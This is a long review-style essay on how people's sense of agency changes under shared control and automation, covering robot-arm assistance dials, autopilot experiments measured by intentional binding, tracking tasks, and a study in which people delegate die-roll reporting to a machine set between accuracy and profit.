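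The two ends of the dial are more informative than the middle. The dial started at 0.5, equally far from both ends, so its starting position cannot explain why 39 trials averaged around 1 and only nine around 0. But each person contributed eight trials, so as few as five people could account for the 39 and two for the nine, so this is only weak evidence that people who cared enough to go to an extreme wanted the robot to steer.

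*Virtual Assistive Robotics Module (VARM)*, a student poster by Desai, Rakow and colleagues, describes the study's participants as preferring more manual control, but the dial settings do not show this. The students built a virtual copy of the experiment that can also record brain activity. They have no results yet, but a simulated arm would make it easy to test many participants with different starting positions.

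### The disagreement angle

Collier and colleagues wanted to detect when the user of a robot arm is losing the sense of control during a reach. A questionnaire cannot do this, so they proposed the angle between the direction the user asks for and the direction the arm actually takes, which a computer can calculate while the arm is moving.

The idea comes from the comparator model, a theory in cognitive science on which people compare the outcome they expected from an action with what happened. A noticeable mismatch weakens their sense of agency. In the robot's case, the expected outcome is the user's command and the actual outcome is the blended command:

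θ_d = arctan2(|a_output × a_user|, a_output · a_user)

a_user is the user's command and a_output is the command the arm carries out. The cross product (×) measures how far the second direction departs sideways from the first, and the dot product (·) measures how much they point the same way. arctan2 converts these two numbers into an angle between 0 and 180 degrees.

If the user pushes along x and the robot's route runs along y at the same speed, an α of 0.25 gives a blend of 0.75 along x and 0.25 along y. The cross product of the user's command and the blend has size 0.25 and their dot product is 0.75, so the arm moves 18 degrees away from the command. The angle is 45 degrees when α is 0.5 and 72 degrees when α is 0.75. The system then scales the movement to the joystick's speed, which leaves the angle unchanged.

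The angle also depends on how far apart the two commands were initially, as the table's middle column and the columns beside it show.

| α | Commands 20° apart | Commands 90° apart | Commands 150° apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 0.25 | 5° | 18° | 13° |
| 0.5 | 10° | 45° | 75° |
| 0.75 | 15° | 72° | 137° |
| 1 | 20° | 90° | 150° |

The angle is a better warning sign than α in one respect, because it stays small for someone who was steering close to the robot's route anyway.

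In the perception test, grasps with large average angles tended to have agency scores below 3. But the angle grows with α in every column of the table, and agency ratings fall as α rises, so larger angles would go with lower ratings even if people ignored the angle. As with path length, the useful comparison is between grasps at the same α. If people at α = 0.75 feel less in control when the angle is 60 degrees than when it is 15, a robot could use the angle to judge their sense of control better than it could from α alone.

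In *SoftNash*, Inui and Ryu (2025) dealt with a similar problem in a system that guides the user's hand by pushing on the handle. They measured conflict by adding up the energy of the push whenever it opposed the hand's movement. A low total could mean that the guide cooperated well or that it barely pushed, so they also divided the conflict by the amount of force delivered. The disagreement angle needs a comparable adjustment for α before anyone can judge how much the angle adds.

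Collier and colleagues suggest that the angle captures the immediate feeling of agency, but they compared it with questionnaire answers, which they class as considered judgements. Participants' estimates of the delay between an action and its effect would have been a closer match, though researchers disagree about how well those estimates predict anything that matters to users.

### How people adjust to assistance

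The disagreement angle assumes that people expect the arm to go exactly where they push the joystick, whatever the level of help. But people learn how a machine responds and steer accordingly. A driver whose car pulls left soon holds the wheel slightly to the right and is not surprised when the car goes straight.

Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested this first with a computer game. Their 24 participants used arrow keys to steer a fast-moving spiked ball into bubbles. They played once without help, once at α = 0.5 and once at α = 1, where the keys affected only the computer's guess about which bubble they wanted. (Aronson and Short state the person's share, 1 − α, instead.) With more help, people popped more bubbles and played differently.

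Without help, most of the 24 participants described specific tactics, such as lining up several bubbles. At α = 0.5, ten said they steered in a general direction, and one said they had stopped caring about accuracy because the system took care of it. At α = 1, 18 described letting the ball's movement guide them, and ten described pressing keys more or less at random. The key presses matched these accounts, with fewer changes of direction as the help increased.

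This makes the disagreement angle harder to interpret. A participant who trusts the robot to handle the details may push the joystick roughly forward and let the robot guide the arm to the bottle. The angle is then large because the person has relaxed, and a robot that responded by reducing its help would take away help the person was happy to use.

Aronson and Short also set up a robot arm in a public walkway and invited passers-by to use it to pick up a cup of sweets. The assistance pulled the arm towards three false targets around the cups. At α = 0.5, the 30 participants succeeded in 42 of their first 120 attempts. The 16 who had succeeded at most once then tried again at α = 0.2 and half the speed, and succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. Five who had done well moved to α = 0.8 and a higher speed, and still succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts. Every participant got a cup at least once.

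People could clearly work against unhelpful assistance, but it is less clear how well they understood it. Someone could partly counteract it by watching the arm and correcting each error, without knowing what the robot was doing. Success rose slightly with experience, but because there was no practice period, people may only have been getting used to the joystick. Some participants did describe deliberate experiments. One moved the arm around first to see how it responded, and others looked for a position where it would stay steady during the descent.

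*Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) builds on this work and treats assistance as a change in the machine the user operates. On this view, a user at α = 0.5 is learning to control a different arm from a user at α = 0. In Collier and colleagues' perception test, the level kept changing without people's knowledge, and they rated each one after a single grasp. This gave them little chance to learn, so the low agency ratings at high α may partly reflect surprise.

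*Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) reports a similar result from a two-handed remote-control task. At first, people without assistance reported less mental and physical effort than either assisted group. The paper suggests that when users are unaware that control is shifting, an active assistant can cause friction until they adapt. A short experiment may therefore make assistance look more tiring than it would be after a week of use.

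People may also keep steering when they would be glad to stop. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) points out that users often cannot tell when a robot has correctly worked out what they want, so they keep using the joystick. Frequent joystick use is therefore poor evidence that someone values manual control. The paper proposes that the robot move in a way that makes its target obvious.

### Choosing a level and being given one

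Nobody in Collier and colleagues' study rated their agency at a level they had chosen. A person who turns the dial to 0.75 knows that the robot will do most of the steering and has asked it to. They might welcome a movement that would feel intrusive if the level were hidden. The study's agency results therefore do not show that people who turned the dial to 1 felt out of control. A fairly direct test would be to have people choose a level, then repeat the grasp at that level without being told who had set it.

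Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, give some reason to expect that choice matters. They described four household robots to 21 people, who rated on a five-point scale how much agency each robot would leave them. In their statistical model, ratings were about 0.9 points lower for a robot the user had taught by demonstration than for one the user steered by remote control. Compared with the same user-steered robot, ratings were about 1.9 points lower for a fully autonomous robot programmed by its manufacturer and about 2.0 points lower for a robot steered by a hired operator.

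Two of these robots act by themselves, and people expected to feel much more in control of the one they had taught. The arm in the dial experiment followed a route that the researchers had programmed, so it was closer to the manufacturer's robot. The survey participants were all under 35 and only imagined the robots, so the sizes of these differences may not carry over to actual use. People also put more weight on keeping control themselves when the stakes were higher, as in preparing a snack for a child with allergies.

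Experiments with working systems have found different effects of assistance on agency. The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* states that studies consistently find that shared autonomy preserves agency and raises satisfaction compared with manual or fully automated control. But Collier and colleagues' participants rated their agency significantly lower at α = 0.5 than with no help. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* cites other studies in which help increased agency.

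The type of help made a large difference in Inui and Ryu's experiment. Twelve people followed a moving target with a pen-like handle under eight modes, including no help, a firm guide and several softer versions. A moderately soft guide gave people a stronger sense of agency and a lower workload than the firm one, with no clear loss of accuracy. A small loss could easily go undetected with only twelve people, although the analysis accounted for each person's repeated ratings. The researchers again chose the modes, so this is more evidence about imposed help.

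In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026), Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues looked for the same trade-off between agency and performance in a simulated kitchen. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs, using eye movements and brain signals to have robots serve food and drink. They steered the robot and chose each action at the lowest level of automation, picked destinations at the middle level, and chose only the meal at the highest.

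Participants generally preferred full automation, which they found easier to use and less tiring. The level of automation had a barely significant overall effect on how much in control participants felt (p = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The paper's introduction says that participants felt significantly less in control at the lowest level, but the results do not support this.

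The quality of the manual controls may explain why agency did not fall more clearly. A joystick responds accurately to hand movements, so people lose some control when a robot changes the direction. Brain signals are noisy, and people have little control to begin with if the system often misreads them.

People can also control a system less directly than by steering it. *Control Without Control* (2026) examines two assistive systems that respond to indirect cues in a person's behaviour, and its interviews suggest that people had less work to do and still felt in control. A dial for α would not capture this, because it records only how much of the movement comes from the person's command.

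### Disabled users

Collier and colleagues warn that their results may not apply directly to disabled people, who may experience agency differently and have different reasons for wanting help. In a thesis proposal, *Leveraging Sense of Agency to Improve the Experience of Control Over Assistive Robots*, Collier planned to interview disabled people about times when assistive technology undermines their sense of control, and proposed robots that estimate the user's agency and adjust their help to match. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the dial experiment with disabled participants.

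*Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024) makes the middle settings look somewhat more credible. People with limited arm mobility tried a robot arm with shared control and preferred a level between manual control and automation. But they had just used a system designed to provide that level, so their preference may also reflect a default.

The most realistic comparison comes from *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026). Users controlled a mobile robot at home through sensors that detect electrical activity in their muscles. By the last day, they finished tasks faster with shared autonomy than with manual control, rated it more usable and reported a similar workload. Shared autonomy saved the most time on trips through several rooms. When the object was close and in plain view, manual control was sometimes just as fast.

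Collier and colleagues' participants had the bottle and the golf ball on a table in front of them, where a person can steer well enough without help. Someone who has only a few working muscles and is fetching a cup from another room has much more to gain from turning the dial up.

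## Choosing a heading for an autopilot and judging one's own control

The robot arm in Collier and colleagues' experiment shared the steering with a person throughout each reach. An autopilot can instead take over a task one step at a time. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) studied how this affects the sense of agency, using a simulated aircraft that had to avoid other traffic. Their 13 participants came from the French aerospace laboratory and had no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft.

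The graded control in this experiment was a scroll wheel that set the aircraft's heading. Turning it changed where the aircraft went but not how much of the work the machine did. The researchers set the level of automation, and at the two highest levels participants did not use the wheel.

### From conflict to feedback

In each trial, the participant watched the aircraft follow a planned route on a screen. After a short, random wait, another aircraft appeared on the route with a red circle around it. Avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, setting it with the scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. The aircraft kept to its old heading until the command was engaged. A green light and a short sound confirmed the engagement. After a delay, the message "resolved" or "not resolved" appeared, and the participant estimated the delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds.

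The researchers told participants that the delay could be anything from 1 to 2,999 milliseconds, but it was always 750, 1,500 or 2,250. The machine detected the conflict at every level, and the levels differed in who carried out the other three steps.

| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets the wheel | Engages the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
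| Automatic decision | Machine | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | Machine | Machine | Person |
| Full automatic control | Machine | Machine | Machine |

Participants completed nine trials at each level, three with each delay, and took the levels in random order. After each set of nine, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

With full automatic control, participants had no button press to time from, so they estimated the time between the green light and the message. This level therefore differed from the others in both what participants did and what they timed.

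### Reading agency from a time estimate

Berberian and colleagues asked for time estimates because people tend to judge a delay as shorter when they caused the effect, which psychologists call intentional binding. *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012) describes the original experiment by Haggard and colleagues, in which people pressed a key that produced a tone 250 milliseconds later. Participants watched a rotating clock hand and reported where it was when they pressed the key or heard the tone.

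When a tone followed a key press, the press seemed to come 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier than when each occurred alone, so the 250-millisecond gap between them seemed to last 189 milliseconds. When the researchers made the finger twitch with a magnetic pulse to the brain, the twitch seemed 27 milliseconds earlier and the tone 31 milliseconds later, which stretched the perceived gap to 308 milliseconds. Many researchers have since treated a shorter estimate of the gap as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

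This measure is useful because participants don't have to answer a question about control. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, point out that people who notice several conditions in an experiment tend to rate them differently, even if they feel equally in control. Time estimates are less open to this bias, but they are noisy, so researchers need to average many trials.

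### Longer estimates and lower ratings

Each time the machine took over another step in the flight task, participants' delay estimates got longer and their ratings of having caused the manoeuvre fell. Both trends were statistically significant. The averages appear only in a chart. Its scale for the delay estimates runs from 1.0 to 1.7 seconds, so the estimates differed by at most 0.7 seconds between the lowest and highest levels of automation. The true delays averaged 1.5 seconds.

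The ratings are weak evidence by themselves. Participants carried out three, two, one or none of the steps, and the rating scale ran from 3 to 0, so someone could have answered by counting the steps they had done. The time estimates are harder to explain this way, because few people would know that a longer estimate is treated as a sign of weaker agency.

Berberian and colleagues also report that the two measures agreed closely: the within-person correlation averaged −0.84. But each correlation used only four points, one for each level of automation. Automation also affected both measures, just as α affected both agency and path length in the robot-arm study. A better test would be whether people who gave unusually high ratings at one level also gave unusually short estimates there.

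The level of automation affected the estimates at the two longer delays but not clearly at 750 milliseconds. This is hard to reconcile with early studies, which found that binding weakens as the delay grows. Berberian and colleagues suggest that people expect different delays from different machines, so binding is strongest when a result arrives about when it should. They compare this with rats, which learn to avoid a food best when illness follows after a normal period of digestion, not immediately. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and another experiment found nearly the reverse. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, a virtual-reality study in which button presses lit a bulb, binding was significantly stronger for active than for passive presses only at a delay of 200 milliseconds, although agency ratings differed between the two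 kinds of press at every delay.

### Assistance that raised the sense of agency

Automation does not always make people feel less in control. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, asked people to use a joystick to keep a thin cursor at the centre of a wide bar that moved unpredictably across a screen. The computer reduced the cursor's distance from the centre by a set percentage. If the joystick alone would have put the cursor 100 pixels away, 33% automation put it 67 pixels away and 90% automation put it 10 pixels away.

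This is the same weighted average as in blended control, with the centre of the bar as the machine's command, so 33% automation means α = 0.33. Two of the settings were negative and pushed the cursor further from the centre. The researchers did not tell participants about any of this. They hid the cursor for the first five seconds of each trial and whenever someone stopped moving it for more than a second, so that people would not notice it moving by itself. Participants then rated their control over the cursor and their performance, each from 1 to 7.

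In the first experiment, 30 people felt more in control at 33% automation than with no help. Their ratings at 66% did not differ significantly from either. With full automation, when the joystick did nothing, they felt less in control than with no help. A second experiment with 30 other people tested high levels of automation. Ratings at 80%, 85% and 90% did not differ significantly from those with no help, but at 95% and 100% they were lower.

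In the study by Ueda and colleagues, 33% was the only level of automation at which people rated their sense of agency significantly higher than with no help. The researchers describe the average rating as starting to fall before 80%, and beyond 90% it dropped clearly below the rating for unassisted control. These results support a more modest claim than the researchers' conclusion that automation strengthened the sense of agency until it exceeded 90%. Strikingly, people still felt about as much in control when the computer removed nine-tenths of their error as when it removed none.

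### Taking credit for the machine's work

The results most likely differ because the tracking task let people take credit for the computer's help. Participants rated their own performance higher as automation increased, and up to 66% automation, each person tended to feel more in control at the settings where they thought they had done better. A person who moves the joystick left and sees the cursor settle on the target can easily believe they put it there. With full automation, participants still rated the performance highly but no longer felt it was theirs.

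The flight task gave participants much less to take credit for. The machine marked the other aircraft with a circle and the participant needed only one suitable heading, so there may have been little room for automation to improve the result. Berberian and colleagues do not report success rates by level. Each step the machine took over also left the participant with less to do. In the tracking task, people kept moving the joystick at every level, so they could continually match their movements with what happened on the screen.

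The autopilot's contribution was also obvious, while the computer's help with tracking was hidden. This may be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura in which assistance increased people's sense of agency even when they knew about it. That experiment built on a study by Wen, Yamashita and Asama, in which participants moved a dot towards a goal. They felt more in control when the computer ignored key presses that would have moved the dot the wrong way than when it carried out every command.

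Continuous movement cannot be the whole explanation either, because people in the robot-arm experiment steered throughout and still felt less in control as α rose. The robot mainly shortened a path whose length did not affect whether the grasp succeeded, but the help in the tracking task brought the cursor closer to where the participant was trying to put it.

In a preliminary experiment described in Berberian and Le Blaye's review, participants supervised a simulated robot as it avoided obstacles, and their commands had 30%, 50% or 70% of the authority over it. Their feeling of control depended on this share and on how well the task went, but not on whether the robot took 400 or 1,000 milliseconds to respond to them. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) summarises earlier work by Coyle and others in which a little assistance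 supported people's sense of agency and a lot reduced it, even when the assistance helped them achieve their goals.

Ueda and colleagues explain the drop beyond 90% with the comparator model, the theory behind Collier and colleagues' disagreement angle. People can easily miss a small correction, especially when they are performing well and everything seems to be going as intended. At 95%, the cursor stays near the target whatever the hand does, so the mismatch with what people expected becomes hard to miss. They found that ratings fell the farther the cursor appeared from where the joystick would have put it. But this distance also grows with automation, so, as with the angle, researchers would need to compare ratings within a single level of automation.

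If this explanation is right, the 90% limit does not apply to every machine. Ueda and colleagues expect people to tolerate even more automation when a machine is hard to predict, such as a tanker that responds slowly to the helm, because people would have only a vague idea of what their own commands should do.

### Unreliable advice

*The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) tested how people respond to a system that may choose badly. Participants pressed an arrow key to avoid a cloud of dots that drifted left or right among other moving dots. In some trials they chose the key, and in others they had to press the one the system chose. A sound followed, and they judged whether the delay between the key press and the sound had been 250, 750 or 1,250 milliseconds. The researchers recruited 40 people and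 analysed the results of 34.

The system had one of three levels of reliability: worse than the average participant, about as good, or better. In half of the trials, it displayed its confidence in each direction. People underestimated the gap by an average of 159 milliseconds with the least reliable system and 127 with the most reliable. This difference appeared only when the system displayed its confidence, when the average was 184 milliseconds with the least reliable system and 121 with the most reliable.

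On the usual reading of binding, people felt more in control with worse assistance, as Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that people put more mental effort into a task when they cannot rely on the system, and that this effort strengthens the sense of agency. They also suggest that the displayed confidence helps people judge how much effort to make. Participants rated the unreliable system as less useful, giving it an average score of 45, compared with 67 for the most reliable one.

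Another result is harder to fit with the usual reading that shorter estimates mean people feel more in control. When the system did not display its confidence, people underestimated the gap by 156 milliseconds if the system had chosen the key for them, but by only 121 if they had chosen it themselves. In the flight task, letting the machine choose the heading had made estimates longer. It would be surprising if people felt more in control when told which key to press. The researchers did not ask participants how much control they felt, because they worried that the question would influence later answers about whether the system was acceptable.

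If time estimates partly reflect effort, the flight results are also harder to interpret. A participant who had just chosen a heading and set the wheel had worked harder than one who only pressed the button. That extra work could explain the shorter estimates at the lower levels of automation, even if it didn't affect the feeling of control.

### Automation and risk-taking

Pilots and drivers who feel less in control might also behave differently. Chen and Zhang (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* with a common laboratory task in which people inflate a balloon on a screen. Each pump earns a little money, but the balloon bursts at an unpredictable size and its earnings are then lost. The usual measure of risk-taking is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst.

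In the first experiment, 55 people either pressed a key for every pump or started the balloon and let the computer pump until they stopped it. They averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer. Chen and Zhang did not measure agency here, and the difference has a simpler explanation. When people pump by hand, the balloon stops growing if they hesitate. When the computer pumps, hesitating makes a burst more likely, so it is sensible to stop early.

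A second experiment, with 43 participants, removed this difference by having the computer do the pumping at every level. Only the participants' degree of control over the start varied.

| Who controls the start | Average agency rating (1–7) | Average pumps |
|---|---|---|
| The computer starts at a random time | 3.77 | 20.5 |
| The person presses a specified key when prompted | 4.10 | 21.2 |
| The person presses a specified key at a time of their choice | 4.58 | 21.7 |
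| The person presses any key at any time | 5.12 | No significant difference from the row above |

Letting people choose when and how to start made them feel more in control of the inflation, and up to a point they took slightly more risk. Chen and Zhang conclude that the sense of agency fully accounts for the effect of automation on risk-taking. Their analysis cannot establish this, because participants rated their agency after each balloon, when having just collected a large sum might have made them feel more in control. The analysis also treated trials from the same person as independent, as Collier and colleagues' did. The effect on behaviour was small, a difference of about one pump between the first and third rows.

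The third experiment varied the reliability of a warning that flashed when the balloon was about halfway to bursting. The 51 participants knew whether it had an 80%, 50% or 20% chance of appearing. With the most reliable warning they averaged 37.4 pumps and an agency rating of 3.91, compared with 32.5 pumps and 3.46 with the least reliable. But anyone who had learned when the warning appeared could use it to estimate how much further the balloon could go. Participants may have pumped more because they had better information, rather than because they were more willing to take risks. The number of burst balloons did not change significantly, which fits this explanation.

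In this experiment, people reported a stronger sense of agency when the automation was reliable, the opposite of what Vantrepotte and colleagues found. Chen and Zhang attribute the conflict to the type of error, saying that their own system missed warnings while the earlier one gave false alarms. This description does not fit the earlier system well, since it chose between left and right and was either correct or incorrect. A clearer difference is that Chen and Zhang asked people how much control they felt, while Vantrepotte and colleagues inferred agency from time estimates. Neither study used both measures, so the conflict may come from the measures rather than the effect of reliability.

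### The dispute over intentional binding

Researchers on both sides of this dispute accept that people misjudge the time between an action and its result. They disagree about why. Critics argue that two events seem closer together whenever people take one to be the cause of the other, whether or not they intended anything. In support, *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites recent studies that found similar binding without intended actions, and argues that earlier comparisons with involuntary movements had flaws in their methods. Binding also occurs when people merely watch somebody else act, according to the research summarised in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*

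*A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* offers a way to explain binding without intention. In this model, people perceive the times of events imprecisely and have a prior expectation of the gap between a cause and its effect. When they judge that one event caused the other, they shift their estimate of the gap towards this expectation. This can shorten or lengthen the estimate, depending on how late they perceive the action. The model can therefore account for both the estimated gap of 189 milliseconds after a voluntary key press and the 308 milliseconds after a forced twitch.

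Defenders reply that a causal link is not always enough to produce binding. In *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, electrical stimulation made participants push a button that produced a tone. Voluntary pushes seemed to participants to shift in time towards the tone, but stimulated pushes did not, even though they also caused it. *Beyond the “urge to move”* also notes that binding sometimes matches people's explicit judgements of control.

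Temporal binding does not reliably match people's reported sense of agency. Wen and colleagues' review cites studies that found agreement between the two measures and others that did not. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* reports no significant correlation in patients or healthy participants, though it compared binding with questionnaire scores, not with ratings of the specific event people had timed. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, binding was similar whether people acted with another person or a computer, which suggests that a predictable result matters more than a human partner. But in the human pairs, people who led the movement reported more agency and showed stronger binding.

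The simplest causal account has trouble explaining the flight experiment. At three of the four levels, participants pressed the same button and the same kind of message followed. The press caused the result equally at all three, yet the estimates differed. Participants who chose the heading may have had a better idea of what would happen, or paid closer attention. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* lists predictability and attention among the proposed explanations of binding. The flight data cannot separate these from a feeling of control, because handing over a step may change all three.

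Didion and colleagues analysed results from 47 people who played a simple game and gave both time estimates and ratings. Participants wanted a ghost to move towards a reward. In one condition they pressed the left or right arrow key, and in the other they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. The computer then said "left" or "right" aloud, and the ghost moved that way.

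People perceived the gap between their key press and the computer's voice as relatively short, but not the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement. Choosing the direction made no significant difference to either estimate, but it made a large difference to the ratings. Participants mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen its direction, and mostly said they had not when the computer had chosen it. The analysis compared each estimate with the average error for a gap of that length, so it is better evidence that binding was weaker for the movement than that it was absent.

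These results are awkward for both the causal and the responsibility accounts of binding. The computer's voice command caused the ghost to move, so a simple causal account would predict binding there too. If binding measured how far people felt responsible for an outcome, it should have been stronger when they chose the direction. Someone who picks a heading and leaves the autopilot to fly it is much like the player who presses an arrow key. They may rightly hold themselves responsible for where the aircraft goes, and a researcher who collected only time estimates could miss that.

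## A dial that sets an AI agent's goal between accuracy and profit

When a pilot sets an autopilot's heading, it is fairly clear who chose the route. Responsibility is less clear when a person gives a machine only a general aim, such as making money, and leaves it to work out the details. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a dial to test whether people who would not tell a lie themselves will set such an aim to get a machine to tell it. One end of the dial read "maximize accuracy" and the other "maximize profit". The machine did all of the reporting at every setting, so this dial did not divide the work as the robot-arm dial did.

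### Ten die rolls at a cent a pip

In the die-roll task, a person sees the result of a roll, reports a number, and is paid according to the report, whatever the die showed. Köbis and colleagues gave each participant ten rolls and paid one US cent per pip reported, so reporting a 6 earned six cents. A fair die averages 3.5, so an honest person can expect about 35 cents, while someone who reports ten sixes gets 60.

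Everybody saw the same ten rolls (6, 6, 3, 1, 4, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 3), which add up to 35. An honest report therefore earned 35 cents, and lying could add at most 25 cents. To get the full 60 cents, a person had to report eight false numbers, because two of the rolls were sixes.

In the original version of the task, people roll a real die in private, and researchers can detect lying only across a group, when the reports are too high to be luck. Here the die appeared on a computer screen, so the researchers knew what each person had seen. People tend to be more honest in this version, perhaps because they suspect someone can check.

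Researchers have used the task in hundreds of studies, and Köbis and colleagues cite work linking behavior in it to fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. That evidence comes from people who report results themselves. It gives some reason to treat a false report as a sign of dishonesty, but it does not establish that a dial setting is one too.

### Four ways to report a roll

Study 1 had 597 participants, recruited in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers randomly assigned them to four conditions. The control group reported their own rolls, and the other three groups had a machine report for them.

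One group wrote rules for the machine, specifying which number it should report for each of the six numbers the die could show. An honest participant matched every number to itself, and a participant who wanted the maximum entered 6 for all six.

Another group chose one of three sets of training data, meaning examples for the machine to copy. Each set showed ten rolls and the reports for the first five. For the rolls 6, 6, 3, 1 and 4, the reports were the same numbers in the honest set, 6, 6, 3, 6 and 4 in the partly dishonest set, and all sixes in the fully dishonest set.

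The last group set the dial, which had five unlabelled notches between its two labelled ends. The "AI agent" behind it was a short program with a target total for each setting. It picked one of the ten reports at random, changed it, checked the new total, and repeated this until it reached the target. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues followed the same procedure in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (2025), where the seven targets were 35, 39, 43, 48, 52, 56 and 60 cents. One notch away from accuracy, for example, the program had to add four pips, which it might do by changing a 1 to a 5. Participants in the original study never saw these totals and had only the two labels to guide them.

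Study 2 repeated the experiment with 801 people, but participants in the three machine conditions could choose whether to delegate or report the rolls themselves. The table counts only those who delegated, plus the control group, who had no machine to delegate to.

| Condition | People in Study 1 | People in Study 2 | Honest in both studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting oneself | 152 | 205 | About 95% |
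| Writing rules | 142 | 104 of 195 | About 75% |
| Choosing training data | 150 | 103 of 201 | About 50% |
| Setting the dial | 153 | 99 of 200 | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate with training data or the dial than with rules, but about half delegated in every condition. If people had been looking for a more comfortable way to lie, the dial should have attracted more of them than the rules did. The method seems to have affected what people asked for when they delegated, but not whether they delegated.

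Letting people do the job themselves may still reduce lying. If the 101 people who declined to use the dial were as honest as the control group, about 44% of everyone offered the dial cheated, compared with 88% in Study 1, where delegation was compulsory. Köbis and colleagues recommend always offering this option, or even making it the default. Many people would probably take it. In two later studies, in which participants tried both reporting for themselves and delegating, 74% said they would rather do such a task themselves in future.

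### What random settings would look like

The 15% figure for the dial depends on how the researchers classed its seven settings. They counted only "maximize accuracy" as honest, "maximize profit" as full cheating, and the five settings between them as partial cheating. If everybody had set the dial at random, about one person in seven, or 14%, would have chosen the honest setting. That rate falls within the 95% confidence intervals for the honesty rates in both studies, which were 8–19% and 10–25%.

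| Setting | If chosen at random | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize accuracy (honest) | 14% | 12% | 16% |
| Any of the five notches between (partial cheating) | 71% | 59% | 40% |
| Maximize profit (full cheating) | 14% | 29% | 43% |

The share of people who set the dial to full profit is much better evidence that people wanted to cheat than the low rate of honesty, which is not evidence of this on its own. In Study 1, about 44 people chose full profit, compared with about 22 expected if people had set the dial at random. In Study 2, about 43 did, compared with about 14 expected at random. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

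However, random settings could still account for much of what happened in Study 1. If 83% of the participants had set the dial at random and the other 17% had deliberately chosen full profit, the random settings would have put about 12% of all participants at accuracy, 59% in the middle and 12% at profit. Adding the deliberate 17% brings full profit to 29%, so this mixture reproduces the Study 1 results almost exactly. Even in this extreme case, the 17% who deliberately asked for a lie would exceed the 5% who lied in the control group, but not the roughly 25% who wrote dishonest rules.

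The same reasoning gives a tighter limit for Study 2, where only 40% of people chose a middle notch. At most 56% can have set the dial at random, and at least 35% must have wanted full profit. People who had chosen to use the dial may have had a clearer idea of what they wanted from it. Both studies support the claim that people cheat more with a dial than when reporting their own rolls, but the claim that they cheat more with a dial than when writing rules is better supported in Study 2.

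Inattention probably doesn't explain many of the settings. About three-quarters of the people who wrote rules filled in all six correctly, which almost nobody would do by chance, and random assignment should have spread careless people evenly across the conditions. Uncertainty is a more plausible problem, because someone who doesn't know what the fourth notch does may pick it more or less arbitrarily even while paying attention.

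Köbis and colleagues also analyzed the size of the reported rolls, without the three categories, and the main findings held. This addresses the worry that "partial cheating" covers everything from 4 extra cents to 21, but it doesn't rule out random settings either. The seven totals average 47.6 cents, so a group that set the dial at random would appear to have claimed half of the 25 cents available to liars.

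Engelmann and colleagues give more detail about which settings people chose. Their 788 participants used an on-screen slider with the same seven settings, and about half saw the original labels. Among that half, 31% chose full profit, 11% chose full accuracy and 20% chose the exact middle. The�other four settings together drew 38%, compared with the 57% expected from random choice. The average setting was 4.80 on a scale from 1 to 7, on the profit side of the midpoint. People as a group were therefore not choosing at random, but the cluster in the middle is hard to interpret. People who chose the middle may have wanted a modest lie, or may have seen it as the safe answer to a question they did not understand.

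### The moral cost of asking for a lie

Köbis and colleagues explain their results by the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen by others, as dishonest. They reasoned that people face this discomfort when they see a 1 and type a 6, and also when they tell a machine to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1. But a person who turns a dial to "maximize profit" never states a false number, and can tell themselves that the machine decided how to make the money.

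In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the research, Rahwan compares this to telling someone to minimise your tax and then looking the other way, which he says feels different from telling them exactly how to lie on the form. Köbis and colleagues cite rental-pricing software whose marketing promised to drive "every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department later sued its maker over an alleged price-fixing scheme. A landlord could use such software without ever asking for prices to be fixed.

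The explanation predicts that people will be less honest when they use training data or the dial than when they write rules or report for themselves. The results fit that prediction, but the explanation does not easily account for how often people cheated when writing rules. A dishonest rule is at least as explicit as a false report, so people should be about as reluctant to write one. Yet Köbis and colleagues found, unexpectedly, that about a quarter of the people who wrote rules cheated, five times the rate in the control group.

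One possible reason is that someone writing rules decides only once, while someone reporting ten rolls has to decide to lie again and again. Delegation may also loosen people's standards even when no machine is involved. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose someone to share out money for them. They tended to choose whoever would give the least away, and donations fell.

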